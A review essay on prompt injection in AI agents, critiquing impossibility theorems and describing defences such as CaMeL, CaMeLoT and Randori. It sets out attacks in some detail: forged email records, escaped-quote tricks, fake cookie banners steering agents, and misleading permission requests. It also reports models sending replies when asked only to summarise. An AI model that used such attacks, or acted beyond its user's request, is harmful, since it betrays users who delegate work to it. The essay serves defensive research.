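Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start with an ideal guesser. It sees the numbers that represent a piece of text inside the model and has to say whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both sources are equally likely, its lowest possible error rate is

$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \text{TV}(P_{\text{trusted}},\, P_{\text{untrusted}})\big)$$

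TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of representations. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A distance of 0.9, for example, gives an error rate of 5%. Perfect recovery of the source therefore requires that the distributions not overlap.

The formula is standard statistics, so the argument depends on whether the overlap exists. Pant and colleagues prove that it does for token embeddings, the numbers a model looks up before any other processing. The word "Thursday" has the same embedding in Dana's request as in the supplier's email. But this shows only that you can't tell who wrote a single word without its context. A model produces its response from the activations in later layers, which combine each word with what came before it, including the message markers. Pant and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that these activations overlap too.

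They defend the assumption by arguing that a model with fully separated representations couldn't process both kinds of text in the same space. That doesn't follow, since a few of a token's numbers could record its source while the rest record its meaning. The two-layer network that Edelman and colleagues constructed works this way with only 12 numbers per token. One of those numbers ends up above 0.5 when the message before the reply came from the user and below −0.5 when it came from a tool. This holds for any text the attacker writes, up to the chosen maximum length. The two distributions don't overlap, and the formula gives an error rate of zero.

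Pant and colleagues describe special tokens as part of the ordinary vocabulary, so they would presumably reply that an attacker can forge the markers the network relies on. An attacker can do this in formats that write their markers in plain text, but not in current chat templates, where ordinary text can't produce a reserved token.

They also compared Llama 3.1 8B's average activations for 300 system prompts with those for 300 messages from chat users. The distance between the two groups, measured by maximum mean discrepancy, rose from 0.61 at the first layer to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at the last layer they measured. They interpreted this as substantial overlap, but maximum mean discrepancy can be small even when two groups have no point in common, so it can't establish overlap. Averaging over a whole text could also hide an activation that records the text's source.

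### What testing can't guarantee

A second argument, from the main theorem, is that an attacker can write the same request in endlessly many ways, for instance in another language or in base64, and training covers only some of them. A model that behaves correctly on the training examples may still fail on the rest.

This is right, but it applies to everything a model learns. A network trained on a million sums isn't guaranteed to get the next one right, but it may still get every sum right. The last step of the proof goes from "cannot guarantee" to "fails" by concluding that the model's decision must differ on some untested wording, which nothing earlier in the proof shows. A model that refused every tool call would be useless, but it would be a counterexample because it would make the same decision on every wording.

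The property in the theorem also isn't resistance to prompt injection. Pant and colleagues call it semantic-faithful control, and it requires that two texts with the same meaning, $u$ and $u'$, lead to the same decisions about refusals, tool calls and the like:

$$u \equiv u' \;\Rightarrow\; \text{decisions}(s, u) = \text{decisions}(s, u')$$

Here $s$ is the developer's text. An assistant could satisfy this condition and still forward Dana's password-reset emails whenever a supplier told it to, in any language or encoding. It could also ignore every supplier and still violate the condition by refusing one of Dana's requests because of a typing error.

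These objections don't refute the weaker claim that a developer can't establish by testing alone that a model will never obey the supplier. Edelman and colleagues could prove their result because they chose the network's weights themselves. For a trained model, a guarantee has to come from an analysis of its weights or from something outside the model. Pant and colleagues accept the second option, since their theorem exempts systems in which separate software authorises tool calls and systems that process trusted and untrusted text in separate networks.

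They also count *ASIDE* as an exception, because it marks every data token in a way that an attacker can't forge. But the model still has to act on those marks, and the *ASIDE* models that Hermon and colleagues tested still answered some questions planted in the data. Neither theorem nor experiment shows that training can't make a model's behaviour depend on the source of its tokens.

### The defence trilemma

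Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a filter that rewrites a prompt before the model reads it. They give each prompt $x$ a score $f(x)$ for how badly the model behaves in response, and call the prompt safe if the score is below a threshold $\tau$. The filter $D$ should have three properties:

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Continuity | Similar prompts have similar rewrites |
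| Utility preservation | $D(x) = x$ for every safe prompt |
| Completeness | $f(D(x)) < \tau$ for every prompt |

They prove that no filter can have all three if the space of prompts is connected, or all in one piece. A simple example uses points on a line from 0 to 1 as prompts, with each point's position as its score and a threshold of 0.5. The filter has to leave 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. By continuity, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, but 0.5 isn't below the threshold.

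So the filter fails on a prompt that scores exactly at the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that this does no harm if the model responds to that prompt harmlessly, such as with a polite refusal. With further assumptions about how steeply the score rises near that point, they show that some clearly unsafe prompts also get through.

Text doesn't form a connected space. There is no sentence halfway between "Parts arrive on Thursday" and "Parts arrive on Friday", and a good filter sometimes has to treat two texts very differently because of one digit in an account number. On a finite set of texts, a filter that replaces every unsafe prompt with one fixed safe prompt preserves utility and is complete. Bhatt and colleagues try to extend the theorem to text by drawing a continuous surface through the scores of tested prompts. The theorem applies to that surface, but the point where the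 filter fails may not correspond to any text an attacker could type.

They also prove a theorem for finite sets, which doesn't require continuity. If a filter leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every prompt safe, it must turn two different prompts into the same one. Take any unsafe prompt $u$. Its rewrite $D(u)$ is safe, so the filter leaves $D(u)$ alone, and both $u$ and $D(u)$ come out as $D(u)$. In Dana's case, the email comes out without the Lisbon line whether or not it originally had one, which is what she would want from a filter. The only drawback is that software looking for evidence of attacks has to keep a copy of the original.

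Bhatt and colleagues list the defences that their main results don't cover, including training, changes to the model's architecture, blocklists and classifiers, output filters, human review, and any system that may reject a prompt instead of rewriting it. Most of the defences in the earlier sections are on that list. The researchers verified their proofs with a computer, which rules out errors of deduction but can't show that the assumptions describe language models.

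One of their own experiments shows how much the result depends on the filter being continuous. They scored GPT-3.5 Turbo's behaviour on 82 kinds of prompt, arranged on a grid, and found 66 of them unsafe. Discontinuous filters that could move a prompt far enough across the grid left none unsafe. However, these filters had access to the scores. A real filter doesn't, so its difficulty is working out which prompts are safe, which the theorem assumes is already known.

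### Documents the user wants followed

Suppose a delivery arrives damaged, and Dana tells her assistant to follow the steps in the supplier's returns document. The steps are to fill in a form, attach photographs and email both to a returns address. Each is an instruction in data, and Dana wants the assistant to carry it out. If a fourth step is to send copies of her last three invoices, identifying who wrote it may not be enough to determine whether the assistant should follow it. The supplier may need the invoices to process the return, or someone may be collecting her other suppliers' prices.

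Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue from examples of this kind. They borrow contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which the norms of a setting determine whether a flow of information is appropriate. To decide whether an action is appropriate, an agent has to know who asked for it, who will receive the result, whose information it involves, what kind of information or action it is, and on what authority it happens. That authority depends mainly on what the user has delegated. An agent would mishandle the returns document if it never followed instructions in data, or if it followed them whenever the user mentioned the document.

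They tested this with 4,200 pairs of business emails, where the two emails in each pair differed in one clause. One version claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply, and the other said only that an automated reply would be fine. In one condition the user asked only for a summary, so the assistant should never have sent anything. In the other, the user asked it to reply. The table shows how often the model sent a reply, in percent.

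| Model | Summary only: neutral email | Summary only: email claims authority | Reply requested: neutral email | Reply requested: email claims authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8 | 54.0 | 97.3 | 97.7 |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 85.1 | 88.2 | 99.7 | 99.8 |

The false claim of authority made little difference. Both models went beyond a simple request for a summary about half the time or more, and Meta-SecAlign, the model trained to resist injections, did so more often. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training covered only more obvious attacks. Meta-SecAlign also completes more ordinary tasks than the original model, so it may just be more likely to use its tools in general.

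They then argue, informally, that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without blocking some legitimate requests. For example, an email might ask for a travel refund and say that the head of department has approved it. The agent should pay if the claim is true but not if it is false, yet an honest and a dishonest sender can write exactly the same email. The formula from Pant and colleagues applies here without any doubtful assumption. The two distributions are identical, so the distance between them is 0, and an agent that has only the email to go on can do no better than chance when both kinds of sender are equally common.

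The argument assumes that the agent has no evidence beyond the text. A clerk with the same email would be in the same position, and offices deal with this by having the clerk look up the approval or phone the head of department. An agent can also check if it has access to a reliable record. The argument therefore rules out perfect judgement from the text alone, for people as well as models, and it applies to ordinary deception as well as prompt injection.

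### A plan the email can't change

Some designs assume that an attacker will fool the model, so they use ordinary code to limit what happens next. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split the work between two language models, one that plans and never reads untrusted text, and one that reads it but has no tools.

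Suppose Dana asks her assistant to find the new delivery date in the supplier's latest email and send it to the warehouse. The planning model sees her request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, along these lines:

```
email = get_latest_email(sender="supplier")
date = ask_reader("What is the new delivery date?", email, type=Date)
send_email(to="warehouse", body=date)
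```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. At the second line, it passes the email to the quarantined model, which returns a date. The interpreter stores the date with a label, called a capability, that records where the date came from and who may see it. Anything the program computes from the date inherits the label. Before the third line runs, a policy written in code checks the tool, its arguments and their labels. The recipient came from Dana and the warehouse may see the date, so the email to the warehouse goes out.

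Suppose the supplier's email also contains an instruction to forward Dana's password-reset messages to a stranger. The quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no tool for sending email and no line of the program forwards those messages, so the worst it can do is return the wrong date.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this guarantee control-flow integrity. The planner alone fixes which tools may run, in what order and under what conditions, before any untrusted data reaches the system. The guarantee holds however well the injection is written, so an attacker gains nothing by trying 800 versions, but only if the interpreter has no bugs and the planner's input really comes from the user.

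Fixing the plan in advance doesn't protect the values that pass through it. If Dana asks the assistant to find the warehouse manager's address in a message and write to him, an attacker who can edit the message can supply his own address. The assistant then follows the correct plan but emails the wrong person. CaMeL's policies are meant for this case. A rule that recipients must come from the user or a trusted contact list would block the email, because the address is labeled as coming from an untrusted source.

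CaMeL doesn't reliably stop the attack on Dana's summary. The program for "summarise this email" has the quarantined model write free text and shows it to her. Unlike a date, a summary can include a remark about Lisbon. Dana can see from the label that the text is based on the supplier's email, but she already knew that.

### What the guarantee costs

Accounts differ widely on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Later tests by other groups found a much larger loss. In one test, an agent using GPT-5.2 completed 86.5% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with no defense and 36.5% with CaMeL in its strictest mode.

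*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a similar figure for GPT-5.2, which scored 37.5% on AgentDojo's banking tasks with CaMeL's policies on, about half its score with them off. The estimate is rough because it comes from only 16 tasks, each run three times. The loss comes largely from the policies, since a rule that blocks an untrusted account number also blocks the correct number on a genuine invoice.

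That paper proposes a replacement, Randori, with formally defined rules for how labels spread. Randori completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. If the result carries over to other kinds of work, much of CaMeL's loss of usefulness was avoidable. So far the result comes from Randori's developers and covers only banking.

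Nikolaou and colleagues address a different cost. CaMeL checks its policies as each tool call comes up, so a long task can fail at the last step. Their system, CaMeLoT, translates the program into a finite set of states and checks every path through it before anything runs. One of its rules reads

$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})\big)$$

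where $\mathbf{AG}$ means "always, on every path" and "tainted" means that a value derives from an untrusted source. If the program breaks a rule, the checker returns the offending path, and the planning model uses it to write a better program. CaMeLoT can also require that something eventually happens, such as closing every ticket the agent opens. It can't check facts that become known only during the run, so CaMeL's own checks stay in place.

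Programs are much harder to write in advance for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The planner can't see whether a cookie banner will cover the page or a browser is already open, so it has to write a branch for each possibility. Foerster and colleagues found that their programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches in AgentDojo. Their agent kept up to 57% of the performance of the best ordinary agents. They left out policies on data because a click at certain coordinates has no fixed meaning that a policy could check.

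An attacker can also exploit the plan's branches. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The program had a branch for closing cookie banners, so the agent followed that branch and clicked through to the attacker's site. They call this branch steering. Control-flow integrity doesn't prevent it because the agent stays within the plan.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes a defence called COBRA, which compares the web requests from an agent's clicks with approved lists of what each site can do. If the agent clicks a disguised advertisement, COBRA can detect a request to a site that isn't part of the task. It can't check the meaning of free text inside a permitted request, or values that never appear in a request. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents that pass work to each other.

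### False facts in place of commands

An attacker who can't get an agent to follow planted instructions can still deceive it with false information. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which planted text containing no commands imitates the facts the agent relies on, such as who sent an email, which button is which, or what an earlier tool call returned.

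A mail tool typically returns each message as a record with labelled fields for the sender, subject and body. The mail server fills in the sender, but the attacker controls the body. In the email example, the attacker writes a body that appears to end the record and begin another one, with a colleague of the user as its sender. Software that parses the record by fixed rules treats it as one email with an odd body, but the model often treats it as two emails. If the user has asked for a reply to that colleague's latest message, the agent carries out the request using the forged message.

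The imitation doesn't have to be exact. Mail tools usually put a backslash before any quotation mark inside the body so that a parser doesn't read it as the end of the field. Models still treated these escaped marks as real boundaries, and the attack succeeded in 38.8% of cases on GPT-5.2 even with dollar signs instead of quotation marks. Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the attack succeeded in 31–43% of cases on records like these and in 33–100% on web pages.

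Choi and colleagues then tested defences on AgentDojo with GPT-5.2, using 108 of these attacks. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column includes only the rates they state in their text.

| Defence | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 86.5 |
| Prompt Guard 2, a classifier | 50.0 | – |
| AlignmentCheck, a model that reviews the agent's actions | 45.4 | – |
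| IsolateGPT, which plans before it reads | 40.7 | – |
| Random codes added to field names | 28.7 | 83.3 |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0 | – |
| CaMeL with policies | 23.1 | – |
| Progent, which restricts tool calls by policy | 22.2 | 81.4 |
| CaMeL, strictest mode | 0 | 36.5 |

AgentDojo's ordinary injections succeeded only 0.2% of the time against the undefended agent, and Choi and colleagues conclude that model training already handles commands well. Those attacks were fixed in advance, so the low rate is weaker evidence than they suggest. But their own attacks were also fixed in advance and succeeded in about half of all cases, so the contrast still matters.

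A bug partly caused CaMeL's 23.1% with policies on. When the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool result, the software dropped the value's label, so the policies treated the value as trusted. The strictest mode stopped every attack. However, these attacks work through the user's task, so some may have failed only because the agent couldn't finish it.

The attacks also worked on products. A planted review made browser agents, including Claude in Chrome, click a button the attacker chose, and a forged comment made coding agents propose running the attacker's command. The coding agents asked the user for permission, but they explained the request with the same false facts, so it looked routine. The Hacker News reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack was valid, and Choi said in July that nobody had told his team of any fix.

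Part of this problem can be solved simply, because the mail server records who sent each message and code can read that record without using a model. A system that took senders, button identifiers and its own history only from such records would be immune to forgeries of them. Other facts exist only in the attacker's text. If the supplier's email gives a new bank account, no label or parser can establish that the account belongs to the supplier, so someone has to check with the supplier by another route.

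### Steps that only the document contains

CaMeL has no good way to handle the returns document, because the planning model has to write the program before anyone reads the document, and the document contains the steps. Foerster and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation of such designs. Fides, a related system, lets the planner choose one action at a time, but it has the same difficulty because it hides the contents of tool results from the planner.

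One option is to show Dana the steps and let the planner use them once she approves them. This is secure if she reads them carefully, but it makes the assistant less useful. Giving the document directly to the planner spares her that work but removes the guarantee of security.

A compromise is to let the document choose among actions that Dana or the developer has approved in advance. The program could offer five, such as filling in a form or emailing a returns address already on file, and let the quarantined model match each step in the document to one of them. Anything else would go to Dana. An attacker could still choose any sequence of approved actions. With five actions and up to four steps, there are $5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780$ sequences, and the design is safe only if all of them are acceptable. That condition is realistic for product returns, but "sort out whatever is in my inbox"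 would require approving nearly everything the assistant can do.

### The case for a fix and the case against

An optimist can point out that current chat formats record the source of every message in a form that attackers can't forge, and that a tiny network can read this record without error. Neither theorem shows that a large model can't learn to read it too and act on what it reads. Where a guarantee is necessary, separate code can already prevent whole classes of harm however badly the model is fooled, and Randori's results suggest that the drawbacks of this approach are shrinking. Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection to buffer overflows, in which data overwrites a program's memory and runs as code. Programmers took about three decades to contain those with partial defences, but memory-safe languages now rule them out by design. On this view, the remaining attacks are ordinary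 fraud, which businesses can survive without eliminating.

Pessimists answer that people want agents for the very tasks that these guarantees exclude. An assistant that only carries out plans made in advance can't deal with a returns procedure, a change of schedule or a colleague's reasonable request. The more a user delegates, the more the agent's decisions depend on text that strangers wrote, and the less her original request determines which actions are right. Attackers can concentrate on claims that the agent can't check. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built an automated attacker that did this, and it succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant that static attacks had beaten less than 1% of the time. A bank can phone a customer about one suspicious payment, but an agent that phoned someone about every claim in every email wouldn't save any work.

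The optimist is right about commands that the user's request gives no reason to follow, such as an instruction to forward password-reset emails during a summary. No known result prevents developers from eliminating those, and CaMeL's design already does so for actions, though with drawbacks. But the pessimist is right that when a request lets the document decide what to do, even a model with perfect knowledge of its sources would sometimes choose wrongly. How much of the problem a fix would remove therefore depends on how many everyday requests an agent can plan without reading anything first. AgentDojo can't be used to measure this because researchers wrote its tasks, and none of these papers measures it on real users' requests.
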